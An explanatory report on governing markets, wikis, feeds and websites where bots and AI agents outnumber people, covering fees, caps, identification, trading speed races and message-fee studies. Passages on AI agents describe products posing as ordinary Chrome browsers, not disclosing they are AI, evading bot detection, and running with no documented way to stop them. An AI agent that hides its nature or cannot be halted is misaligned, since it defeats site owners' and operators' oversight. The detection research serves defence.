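# Governing shared spaces where automated agents outnumber human participants

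## What an automated majority is and what there is to govern

A shared space is a market, site or network whose participants affect one another and draw on common capacity, attention or trust. Examples include stock exchanges, Wikipedia, social networks, web advertising auctions and the web as a whole. A bot is a program that acts in a shared space without a person approving each action, whether it corrects spelling in an encyclopedia or sells futures contracts. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and could stop it. A shared space has an automated majority when bots hold most of the accounts or take most of the actions, as they now do in some spaces. Governing an automated majority means setting conditions on what bots may do and establishing who is accountable when a bot does harm.

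An AI agent is a bot driven by a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that chooses its own steps toward a goal. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to define the term and applied four tests instead. A product had to work with little human oversight, break a high-level objective into smaller ones, change its surroundings rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions. They add that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

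### What to count

Whether bots are a majority depends on what one counts. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reports that bots were usually under 0.1% of editors in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010, yet made about 15% of all edits in 2014. The figures cover different years, so the ratio between them is rough, but the gap is far too wide for the mismatch in years to explain. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes Moltbook, a social network of AI agents, as limiting participation to bots, so most accounts there are bots by design.

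The share of actions attributed to bots also depends on which actions are counted. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the network company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) puts Cloudflare's figure for all web traffic that month at 35.2%. Both figures could be right. A person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, and many bots skip them, so people probably account for a larger share of all traffic than of webpage requests.

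The automated share looks different again when measured by profit. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), published by India's securities regulator, SEBI, covers the country's equity derivatives market. In the year to March 2026, 15% of individual traders and 47% of firms trading on their own account used algorithms. But among those firms and foreign investors, algorithm users made 99% of the gross profit. The study counts anyone who placed at least one algorithmic order in the year as an algorithmic trader, so the 99% overstates the share of profit that came from algorithmic trades.

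Sometimes nobody has labelled the bots. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had records of over 15,000 accounts trading one American stock-index future in May 2010, but no field marked which were programs. They sorted the accounts by behaviour and found 16 that traded constantly while holding very little overnight or even from minute to minute. Those 16 made about 34% of the volume over three ordinary days. They were only one kind of fast trader, and slower institutions used automated selling programs too, so the share of all bots must have been higher.

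### How four of these places work

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If the best buyer offers 99 and the best seller asks 101, the spread is 2, and anyone who wants to buy at once pays 101. In the market that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, orders at better prices trade first, and earlier orders go first when prices are equal, which gives faster traders an advantage. When news changes what a contract is worth, the fastest trader can also take an outdated offer before its owner withdraws it. Traders can send and cancel many orders without trading, and the order-to-trade ratio (orders sent, changed or cancelled, divided by trades completed) measures how much they do this. The public sees prices and quantities but no names, while the exchange records the accounts on both sides of every trade.

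Wikipedia keeps every page's past versions and records which account saved each one and when. An editor who dislikes a change can restore an earlier version, which is called a revert. This makes most damage easy to repair. It also lets researchers count disputes in languages they can't read, which allowed Tsvetkova and colleagues to compare 13 editions. Edits by approved bots appear in the same history as everyone else's, under accounts that carry a bot flag.

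A social feed is a ranked list of posts that a platform's software assembles for each user, partly from what other accounts have liked, reposted or answered. An account that reposts something can therefore affect the feeds of people who have never heard of that account. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on places where people and machines mix, attributes the influence of Twitter's hidden bots to this effect. These bots mostly repost and attract fewer followers than people do, but they skew what the recommendation system treats as popular. Readers have no equivalent of a page history to show them why a post appeared in their feed.

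Automated ad sales happen between a reader's click and the page appearing. The site's software offers an empty slot on an ad exchange, along with some information about the page and the visitor. Advertisers' programs return bids within a fraction of a second, and the winner's ad loads with the rest of the page. The advertiser pays for the view, or for a click if one follows. No person takes part in the sale, and a bot that loads the page triggers the same auction as a reader would. The industry calls views and clicks that do not come from a real potential customer "invalid traffic", and the site still gets paid for them unless somebody notices.

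### Costs that land on others

Much of the case for governing bots rests on external costs, the burdens that one participant's activity places on others without compensating them. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) gives a clear example from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers. The foundation keeps copies of recently read pages in data centres close to readers. People tend to want the same pages at the same time, so a nearby copy usually serves them. Crawlers, bots that collect pages in bulk, also request pages that hardly anyone opens, and those requests go to the core data centre. Bots accounted for about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

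Automated traffic can slow pages for human readers. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, enough people played a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan to double the foundation's network traffic, and some pages loaded slowly for about an hour. The foundation keeps spare capacity for such surges, but less of it remained because bandwidth use for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely due to programs gathering material for AI models.

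A Wikipedia contributor who writes as HaeB did not put all the blame on the crawlers. HaeB commented under the article that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even a considerate operator had no less burdensome way to get them. Mueller answered that crawlers also take material the foundation does offer in bulk. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the size of an external cost depends partly on what alternatives the people who govern a space provide.

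Bots can also benefit others. High-frequency trading programs generally make trading cheaper for everyone else, as the 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues notes, though they can worsen a crash. Reducing the number of bots is therefore a poor goal in itself.

### The tools

In *Not all who are bots are evil*, Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues (2022) compared how nine platforms govern bots and found three forms of control: written policies, technical limits, and the social norms that develop around both. Most tools in use combine these forms.

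Under prior approval, a bot may act only after the governors of a space have accepted its stated task. Wikipedia works this way. The check comes before the bot can do any harm, but someone must spend time on each application.

A rate limit caps how many actions a participant may take in a given time. Under Wikipedia's policy, bots should usually wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they are fighting vandalism. A fee lets operators choose how many actions to take but charges for them. An exchange, for example, can charge a message fee on orders and cancellations as well as completed trades. Some publishers now send bots to a paywall, according to *State of the AI Bots*, a report by TollBit, which sells such a paywall. A cap restricts actions regardless of their value, whereas a fee lets through whoever finds an action worth the price, which may just mean whoever has more money.

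Identification means telling others that an account is a bot, or who runs it. Telegram and Wikipedia require the word "bot" in the account's name. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each request, which a website can check against a published key. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and found no other that did this.

Governors resort to detection and removal when bots hide what they are. A platform looks for signs such as very frequent posting and closes the accounts that show them. Platforms miss some bots and mistake some people for bots. Makhortykh and colleagues mention human Twitter users whom the platform misclassified in this way. Removal also works poorly where new identities are easy to create, because a banned participant can come back under a new name.

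An emergency halt applies to everyone at once. On 6 May 2010, the price of the index future that Kirilenko and colleagues studied fell steeply, and buy orders in the book dropped below 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no orders could execute. Prices steadied when trading resumed, which is consistent with the halt having worked, though a single episode can't show what would have happened without it.

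Liability holds the operator responsible for what the bot did, as when a regulator fines a brokerage whose faulty program floods an exchange with orders. Makhortykh and colleagues consider it an open question on many platforms whether to sanction the bot, its developer or both. The choice matters most where new accounts are easy to create, because the operator can easily replace a closed account but would still have to pay a fine.

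Norms are shared expectations of conduct that people uphold by approval and disapproval, without technical force. The web's best-known example is robots.txt, a file in which site owners ask crawlers to stay out of some or all of their pages. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works to the extent that crawler operators care about their reputation or fear that site owners will otherwise start blocking crawlers.

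### How to tell whether a rule worked

Suppose an exchange introduces a message fee and the number of orders falls by a fifth. The fee may have caused the fall, or the market may have gone quiet that month. The usual remedy is to find a control group, a similar market that the rule did not touch, and subtract its change:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (control group after − control group before)

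The answer is only as good as the assumption behind it, that without the rule both groups would have moved alike.

Patankar and Rath give figures that illustrate both the calculation and the problem with it. From November 2024, India's regulator allowed each exchange to offer weekly contracts on only one stock index. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the number of traders fell by 26.8% in index options and by 9.4% in options on single companies. If traders in single-company options are used as the control group, a fall of 17.4 percentage points is attributed to the rule.

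But company options are an imperfect control. The same package made buyers of both kinds of option pay their premium upfront, and the same person can trade both. If people who gave up index options left the market altogether, the rule also lowered the control group's figure and 17.4 is too low, but if they moved to company options, it is too high. Patankar and Rath do not claim a causal effect. The rule was not aimed at bots, but a study of a message fee faces the same difficulty, because trading programs move between markets at least as easily as people do.

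### Scripted bots and AI agents

Most of the evidence on governing bots concerns scripted ones. A programmer sets the task in advance and the bot repeats it, for example by replacing broken links on one page after another. Whoever approves such a bot knows roughly what it will do, although Tsvetkova and colleagues found that well-meant Wikipedia bots could still undo one another's edits for years. An AI agent instead receives a goal, such as "make money", the example Staufer and colleagues give. Its operator may not know beforehand what steps it will take, so whoever approves the stated task is approving much less of what the agent goes on to do.

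Scripted bots also tend to have a recognisable pace. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) describes how website defences developed on the assumption that a visitor is either a person or a bot. AI agents fit neither description well, and many of them work through an ordinary browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) set up a test website where people and seven AI browsing agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished all seven from the people and from one another.

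*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) provides similar evidence. It covers 72 visits by people, 432 by scripted bots and 216 by AI agents. The bots were generally the most repetitive and the people the most varied, with the agents often in between. Four statistical classifiers recognised all 24 human visits in the test and erred only in telling bots from agents. Timing alone was a poor clue, because an operator can easily change it. So an AI agent's pace passes as human under at least one widely used defence, but looks less human to a researcher who records every scroll. The test included only 24 human visits, though, and operators who want to avoid detection will presumably adapt.

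Many agents also have no reason to disclose that they are AI. Of the 30 products in the Index, 21 had no documented practice of doing so by default, and six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

The operator is also harder to identify. One company may supply the language model, another the agent built on it, and a customer the goal. Staufer and colleagues observe that with business products, neither the platform nor the customer fully controls the result. Four of the 30 products run autonomously without any documented way to stop them, which conflicts with the idea that an operator is someone who can stop the agent.

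Whether the older lessons carry over to AI agents may well depend on the tool. A limit of one edit every ten seconds slows an AI agent as much as a script, provided the site can tell whether it is dealing with one participant or fifty. Prior approval depends on a task that someone can describe in advance, and liability depends on an operator whom someone can find.

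## What theory predicts about crowding, speed races and cheap identities

Much of the theory behind these tools is older than AI agents, and some of it is about polluters and fishing boats. It also applies to agents because it concerns incentives. A company deciding how many pages its crawler should fetch faces much the same choice as a factory owner deciding how much smoke to emit.

### Crowding

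Suppose ten companies run crawlers on one website. The first pages a company collects in an hour are worth about $12 per thousand to it, and the value falls by a dollar with each thousand, so after q thousand pages another thousand is worth 12 − q dollars. If crawling is free, each company continues until more pages are worth nothing, at q = 12, and the site handles 120,000 requests an hour.

Suppose an additional thousand requests does Q/20 dollars of harm to the site and its readers, where Q is the total load in thousands. At a load of 120, the last thousand does $6 of harm and is worth nothing to the company that sent it. No company has a reason to limit its requests, because the harm falls on other people.

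The best load is the one at which another thousand pages is worth exactly as much as the harm it does:

12 − q = 10q/20

This gives q = 8 and a total load of 80, at which another thousand requests does $4 of harm. If the site charges $4 per thousand, each company chooses to stop at 8 because further pages are worth less than the fee. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian fee. The value of the crawling minus the harm rises from $360 to $480 an hour. The fee doesn't affect this total because it only moves money from the companies to the site.

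A cap of 8,000 pages per company would have the same effect. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that, in general, a regulator who knows everything can reach the same outcome by setting either a price or a quantity. He thought that economists' usual preference for prices had little theory behind it. The choice matters when the regulator doesn't know what the activity is worth to those who engage in it, which is usually the case with bots.

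If pages become worth $3 more per thousand to every company after the site has set its fee or cap, perhaps because material for training AI models has become scarce, each company collects 11 thousand pages under the fee and still 8 thousand under the cap. The best load lies between these two outcomes, at a point that depends on how steeply the harm rises. The table compares the original site with one close to overload. At a load of 80, another thousand requests does $4 of harm on either site, but beyond that the harm rises much faster on the second.

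| Rise in harm per extra thousand requests | Best load | Load under the fee | Load under the cap | Hourly loss under the fee | Hourly loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (spare capacity) | 100 | 110 | 80 | $7.50 | $30 |
| $0.40 (close to overload) | 86 | 110 | 80 | $144 | $9 |

Weitzman's general result, rewritten for a harmful activity, is:

advantage of the fee over the cap = σ²(v − h) / 2v²

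Here σ² is the variance of the surprise in value (9 in the example, from a surprise of $3 either way). The slope v is how fast the value of extra requests falls as the total load grows (10 cents per thousand), and h is how fast the harm rises. The fee does better when v is larger than h, and the cap does better when v is smaller. So a site with spare capacity should lean towards a fee, and a site that might crash should lean towards a cap. Weitzman also noticed from the formula that a fee can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than a cap can, so a regulator unsure of both slopes may reasonably prefer the cap.

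In this example, the surprise hit all ten companies at once. If each company instead had its own independent surprise of the same typical size, some would crawl more while others crawled less, and the total would move much less. The fee would also shift crawling towards the companies that valued it most. By Weitzman's formula for many producers, the fee is then better by $27 an hour, even on the site close to overload. This advantage disappears once the correlation between the companies' surprises exceeds one-sixth. The correlation is probably well above that for bots that react to the same news or AI agents that run on the same few language models, so caps seem better for them wherever overload is a danger.

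Weitzman mentions in a footnote another kind of correlation that also favours caps. Sometimes an activity is most valuable just when it does the most harm. This could happen on a website during a big news event, if crawlers come for the new pages while readers are keeping the servers busy.

*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* argues that the case for quantity limits depends on holding the fee fixed. If the fee can rise with the harm, or if the regulator can adjust it after learning more, the fee does better. On the site close to overload, a fee that followed the harm would bring the load to 86, the best level. Weitzman had already conceded that his comparison would be irrelevant if regulators could adjust continually and producers responded at once. Those conditions were hardly realistic for factories in 1974, but they are more realistic for a website that can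 quote a new price with every request, provided the operators have programmed their bots to read and respond to the price.

Setting the ideal fee still requires an estimate of the harm. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, considered this so difficult that they proposed choosing an acceptable standard instead and using charges to reach it. A website, for example, might decide that pages should load within a second and raise its fee until they do. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, adds that if running the scheme has fixed costs, the regulator needs to know how much the fee would change behaviour as well as how large the harm is. Even with accurate prices, a billing system isn't worth running if it costs more than the congestion it prevents.

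The formula also assumes that participants' own costs have a fairly simple structure. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, found that it extends easily to fisheries if a boat's costs split into one part that depends on its catch and another that depends on the fish stock. This assumption works for fish that swim in schools but might fail where boats have to search for fish. It could also fail for crawlers, because an overloaded site slows them too and so changes the cost of collecting each extra page.

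### The speed race

In the crowding model, it doesn't matter whose request arrives first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that on a stock exchange, arriving first can be decisive. They traced the race for speed to the fact that exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a trading firm has a standing offer to sell a share at 101 when public news raises the share's value to 103. The firm and four equally fast rivals see the news at the same instant. The firm sends a cancellation, while each rival sends an order to buy at 101. The exchange must handle one of the five messages first, so the firm has a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time. Its expected loss is four-fifths of 2, or 1.6, although it reacted as fast as anyone and nobody had secret information. Traders call this sniping; economists call it latency arbitrage.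 To cover such losses, firms that post offers have to set a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay.

A firm that buys a faster connection wins every race, but only until the others buy one too. Each firm then has a one-in-five chance again, all five have paid for the connection, and the prize of 2 still gives them a reason to buy the next upgrade. Competition has moved from thousandths of a second to millionths and sometimes billionths.

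Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. This weakens the speed race in two ways. First, the owner of an outdated offer usually has time to withdraw it before the auction. A rival who is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in a window of that length just before the deadline, which happens about one time in 10,000. Second, if several firms do try to buy at an outdated price, they have to compete on price rather than speed, which pushes the price towards 103 and leaves little profit for the sniper.

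Batching may also relieve crowding. An exchange that processes orders one at a time can develop a backlog when many arrive at once. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that continuous markets are implicitly designed as if computers were infinitely fast, whereas batching "respects the limits of computers."

For years researchers couldn't measure the cost of speed races, because ordinary market data omit failed attempts. When a sniper's order arrives too late, nothing in the order book changes. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using every message to and from the London Stock Exchange, including the replies sent to firms that were too late. Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain the records, about 2.2 billion messages covering 350 large companies over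 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, on the same side and at the same price, at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the runner-up's, and random delays inside the exchange's computers decided the result. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

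Each race was worth about £2 on average, and in roughly a fifth of them the winner had lost money a second later. But the races accounted for about a third of the effective spread, a measure of what investors pay to trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that a market design without latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in total in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

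The findings on how often races occur and how fast they are look solid, at least for London in 2015, because the researchers could observe both winners and losers. The 17% is less certain because it comes from a model in which firms pass their savings on to investors, and no exchange switched to batch auctions as part of the study. The global figure is shakier still, since it extrapolates from nine weeks in one country to the whole world, and it ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. It may also matter that Budish helped to invent the remedy. But the paper makes fairly modest claims about the harm and acknowledges that ordinary households needn't worry about sniping when they plan their savings.

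There are also theoretical objections to batch auctions. In *Discrete or continuous trading?*, Haas and Zoican (2016) modelled a market in which an auction can close before a fast trader has finished processing new information. The trader's offer is then out of date when it executes, and better-informed rivals profit from it, but competition among those rivals narrows the spread. Haas and Zoican concluded that batch auctions can make trading more expensive overall unless they are particularly frequent or particularly rare.

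Taiwan's stock exchange provides a real test in reverse, because it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) credits continuous trading with higher volume, narrower spreads and more stable prices. But Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with an obvious interest in the answer, and the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere at the time, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Compared with South Korean shares over the same weeks, the Taiwanese results look more like what Budish, Cramton and Shim would expect, with more sniping and more expensive trading after the switch.

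In 2014 the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said batch auctions were worth considering, but *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) reports that all 13 US stock exchanges were still using continuous order books six years later. Aquilina and colleagues offer a partial explanation, noting that the firms profiting from the race have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

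### Cheap identities

Fees and auctions can work without identifying participants, but exclusion requires knowing who is being excluded. The theory of repeated games gives a simple way to see how much depends on this knowledge.

Suppose an operator can gain an amount g once by breaking a rule, after which the other participants shut it out for good. Taking part is worth c per period, so the operator loses c in every later period. A loss in the next period counts for only a fraction δ of a loss today, because the operator is impatient or might have left anyway. A loss two periods away counts for δ², and so on. The total is:

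cδ + cδ² + cδ³ + … = cδ/(1 − δ)

Exclusion deters the operator if it would lose at least g in total, where g is its gain from misbehaving. With g = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the operator would lose 9 to gain 5, so exclusion deters it.

Now suppose a new account costs 0.5 and comes with a clean record. The excluded operator buys one, which reduces its penalty for cheating from 9 to 0.5. Cheating therefore leaves it 4.5 better off, and it can cheat again in the next period.

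One solution is to charge at least 5 for a new account. Another is to make newcomers wait before they can earn anything. If a new account costs 0.5 and earns nothing for its first seven periods, the total penalty is about 5.2, which is just enough. Both measures penalize honest newcomers as much as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart. Joining may not be worthwhile for someone who wants to take part only briefly.

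Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a better convention could spare honest newcomers this treatment. In their model, players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

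When names are permanent, players can punish whoever cheated last time, and everyone cooperates. Full cooperation is still possible with disposable names if one act of cheating by anybody makes everybody stop cooperating forever, because that threat deters cheating. But a single malicious player or a single mistake could then end cooperation for the whole community, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

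A sturdier convention is for newcomers to pay dues. Established players sometimes take advantage of newcomers, who put up with it because they will be established players themselves in the next period. Starting again under a new name means paying the dues again, so people keep their names and behave. The average payoff per period is then about:

1 − α/(2 − α)

Full cooperation would give an average payoff of 1. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the average is about 0.95, and if a quarter leave, it is about 0.86. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better. Their examples of dues include eBay sellers waiting for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and *Magic* card traders expecting the person without a reputation to post their cards first.

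An entry fee can also deter cheating, but it works badly if some players are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider players who stay for ten periods on average, some of whom are rich enough to care about money only a hundredth as much as the rest. To stop the rich players from cheating, the fee has to be worth about 110 units to a poor player. Poor players can expect to gain only about 10 units from a lifetime of honest play, so they stay away.

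Bots probably make the problem harder. The model gives each player one name at a time, whereas an operator can open a thousand accounts on the same day and leave most of them idle. When the site bans one, the operator switches to another that has already served its waiting period, so the penalty is again only the price of an account. The waiting period is more of a burden on a person who wants to talk to somebody today than on an operator, who can keep a stockpile of idle accounts at very little cost.

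Easily opened accounts also undermine per-account caps. If each of the ten crawler companies opens a second account, its combined cap rises from 8 thousand pages to 16 thousand, and it goes back to collecting the 12 thousand it wanted. The flat fee of $4 per thousand pages still works, because splitting requests between two accounts doesn't reduce the bill. Weitzman's comparison leaves out this advantage of fees, since a factory can't easily pass itself off as two.

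Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy was a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym, using encryption that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary itself. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. Other members know that a banned person can't return with a second certificate, though they never learn who the person is. Members may still use ordinary disposable names, but others have little reason to trust anyone who does.

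For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator. If each agent got its own, an operator could start another agent whenever it needed a clean record. The remedy also depends on people not lending out their real identities, and on someone deciding how wide a community each certificate should cover. A certificate that covers all auction sites leaves a cheat fewer places to start over than one that covers a single site, but it also lets people link more of an honest member's activity.

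### Ostrom's conditions for a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources for a long time. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Her cases are a useful correction to the crowding model because in many of them the users limited themselves without a government setting a fee or a cap, although they generally knew who their neighbours were.

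About half of her conditions rely on that knowledge. Clear boundaries mean that everyone knows who may use the resource. Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher for repeat offenders, but they can't escalate if an offender uses a new name each time. Users should have a say in changing the rules, but voting gives them little influence if one operator can cast fifty votes. Cheap ways to resolve disputes help only if both parties turn up and stay to honour the result.

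Monitoring depends less on recognising individuals. A site can measure its total load, or see that somebody has damaged a page, without knowing who was responsible. Rules that suit local conditions don't always require identifying users either, since a site can slow all automated traffic at busy times. The last two conditions are that higher authorities should respect the users' right to organise and that large systems should be built up from smaller ones. Neither depends directly on recognising individuals, though someone has to be able to speak for each smaller group.

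Bots may still be able to share a commons if, for example, its members are the operators, who are fewer than their bots and harder to replace. But Ostrom's cases suggest that a community of bots with disposable names would lack most of what made self-government work in the places she studied.

### What the models leave open

The calculations above require numbers that only observation can provide, such as how fast harm rises on a particular site or how similarly different operators react to the same event. The measured effects of real fees matter too, because a corrective fee that is ideal in theory can do less good than expected if it drives away the traders who kept trading costs low for everyone else.

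All these models assume that participants pursue their own advantage sensibly and settle into a stable pattern, but programs don't always do so. Bidding programs can keep raising and lowering their bids in response to each other without ever settling, and pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. An AI agent might ignore a fee if its instructions don't mention costs, so the fee would have no effect until the operator sees the bill.

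The models also provide no basis for deciding whose losses should count. The crowding calculation treats a dollar of value to a crawler company as equal to a dollar of inconvenience to readers. This convention is common in economics, but the volunteers who write an encyclopedia may not accept it.

Whether exclusion deters an agent depends on how much weight it gives the future, which is perhaps the hardest thing to know. With g = 5 and c = 1, exclusion deters only if δ is at least five-sixths. An agent started for one errand and then deleted has no future in the space to lose, so its δ is close to zero. The company behind it may expect to be there for years. The same ban can therefore be a serious threat or no threat at all, depending on whether it applies to the company.

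## Rate limits and message fees, before and after they came in

Between 2009 and 2012, exchanges and regulators in India, Canada, Italy and Norway began charging traders for sending orders as well as for trading. Economists then compared each market before and after the change. Their studies are probably the best evidence on the effects of charging for automated activity, but the results conflict. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, got worse in Canada and seemingly in Italy, and held steady in Norway. In India it improved after one fee and hardly changed after another.

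Message fees can do harm because many of the traders who send the most orders are market makers. A market maker keeps offers to buy and sell posted and earns the spread between them. It has to replace its offers whenever news arrives, before others trade against the outdated prices, so it may send dozens of orders for every trade it completes. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite Nasdaq OMX data in which market makers sent over 80% of all orders from high-frequency firms. A fee meant to reduce nuisance traffic can therefore easily fall on market makers.

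### What each rule charged for

The five rules differed in what they counted and what they let through.

| Place and start | Introduced by | Charge | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, October 2009 | The exchange | A fee on firms whose daily order-to-trade ratio in futures and options passed a threshold | None |
| Canada, April 2012 | The regulator | A small fee on every message | None |
| Italy, April 2012 | The exchange, at the regulator's request | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above 100 per trade each day, up to €1,000 per firm | None |
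| India, July 2012 | The regulator | A fee on algorithmic orders above a daily ratio | Orders within 1% of the last price; market makers |
| Norway, September 2012 | The exchange | 0.05 kroner per message above 70 per trade each month | Orders that lasted over a second; changes that improved the price or quantity |

Suppose a program sends 12,000 orders and completes 100 trades, a ratio of 120:1. If it did this in one day in Milan, it would be 2,000 orders over the limit and owe €20. Over a month in Oslo, if every order counted, it would be 5,000 over and owe 250 kroner. But if half of its orders lasted more than a second or improved the price, Oslo's exchange would count only the other 6,000. The ratio would then be 60:1, and the program would owe nothing.

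The program could also lower its ratio by trading more. Friederich and Payne raised this possibility in *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, a British Government Office for Science pilot study of the Italian fee. Milan's rule counts trades regardless of size, so 20 extra trades of one share each would lower the program's ratio to about 100:1. Oslo's rule ignores trades worth less than 500 kroner, which closes most of this loophole. The counting period matters too, because a monthly limit lets a firm make up for a burst of orders later in the month, while a daily limit does not.

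### Market makers pull back in Canada and Italy

The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC) introduced Canada's fee. This non-profit body monitored trading on all the country's stock exchanges and recovered its costs from the industry. It originally divided those costs according to trades alone. From 1 April 2012 it also counted messages, meaning every order, change, cancellation and trade.

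Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that messages fell by about 30% from March to April and that spreads widened by 9%. Institutions paid more to trade. Retail traders, ordinary people who invest through a broker, paid no more than before when they accepted an existing offer. But in a later version of the paper, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2018), Malinova and colleagues put the rise in spreads at 13% and found that retail investors paid 9% more. Institutions' costs rose by almost 29% when they accepted existing offers.

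Both versions agree that messages fell by 30% and that spreads widened, so those results look fairly solid. The cost to retail investors is less certain, since it appeared only in the revision. But even the 2013 draft found that, after the fee, retail traders lost more to better-informed traders on the offers they posted, which accounted for nearly half of their trading.

*High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) reports that high-frequency traders' daily messages fell by about 20%. Malinova and colleagues report in their later version that market makers' orders fell by more than 30%. The two papers probably classify traders differently, but both found a large response. Because the fee applied to every Canadian exchange, none of them could serve as a control group.

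The size of the response is puzzling because the fee was so small. In April 2012 it was about 0.022 cents per message, plus 5.5 cents per trade. A market maker that sent 100 messages for each trade would have paid 2.2 cents for them, while the exchange paid it a rebate of over 60 cents when somebody accepted a typical offer of 200 shares. Malinova and colleagues point out that traders didn't know at the time how small the fee was. IIROC worked out its charges after the month had ended, and the price of a message depended partly on how many messages everyone else had sent. Some firms may have cut back for fear of a much larger bill. Traders had to guess the price when they decided how many messages to send, whereas the theory of corrective fees assumes they know it.

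Milan's exchange, Borsa Italiana, introduced its fee one day after Canada's. The Italian regulator, Consob, had asked for the fee because it worried that traders were creating a false picture of supply and demand by posting orders and cancelling them before anyone could trade against them.

Very few firms had to worry about the fee. According to a Consob study that Friederich and Payne cite, seven of roughly 90 member firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and one had averaged 1,947. After the fee came in, the market's average daily ratio dropped from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and the fee raised almost no money. That is a strong reaction to a charge capped at €1,000 a day, and Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms were more afraid of what Consob might do next.

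Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from five other countries over the two months before and after the fee. Spreads did not change significantly relative to the control group, but the quantity on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% at the five best prices. Over a run of ten trades, prices moved about 45% further than before. Somebody buying a few shares would hardly have noticed, but a pension fund buying thousands would have used up the cheapest offers sooner and paid more for the rest. The total quantity on offer across all exchanges also fell, so market makers had not simply moved to a competing exchange without a fee.

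*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) attributes to Friederich and Payne a finding that Italian spreads widened by 15%. The accepted version of Friederich and Payne's paper contains no such finding, and the figure may come from an earlier draft. Their pilot study did find that spreads had widened by about 7% relative to a control group. The later result deserves more weight, because the pilot used only three weeks of data from after the change and its control shares were generally much more heavily traded than the Italian ones.

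*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) compared Italian shares with control groups, including German shares, from 2011 to 2013 and found that the fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. This conflicts with Friederich and Payne less than it seems to, because they also found no change in spreads, and Capelle-Blancard's daily data covered spreads and trading volumes but not the quantities on offer. The damage Friederich and Payne found might also have faded over a longer period, although their results were the same when they extended their study to four months after the fee.

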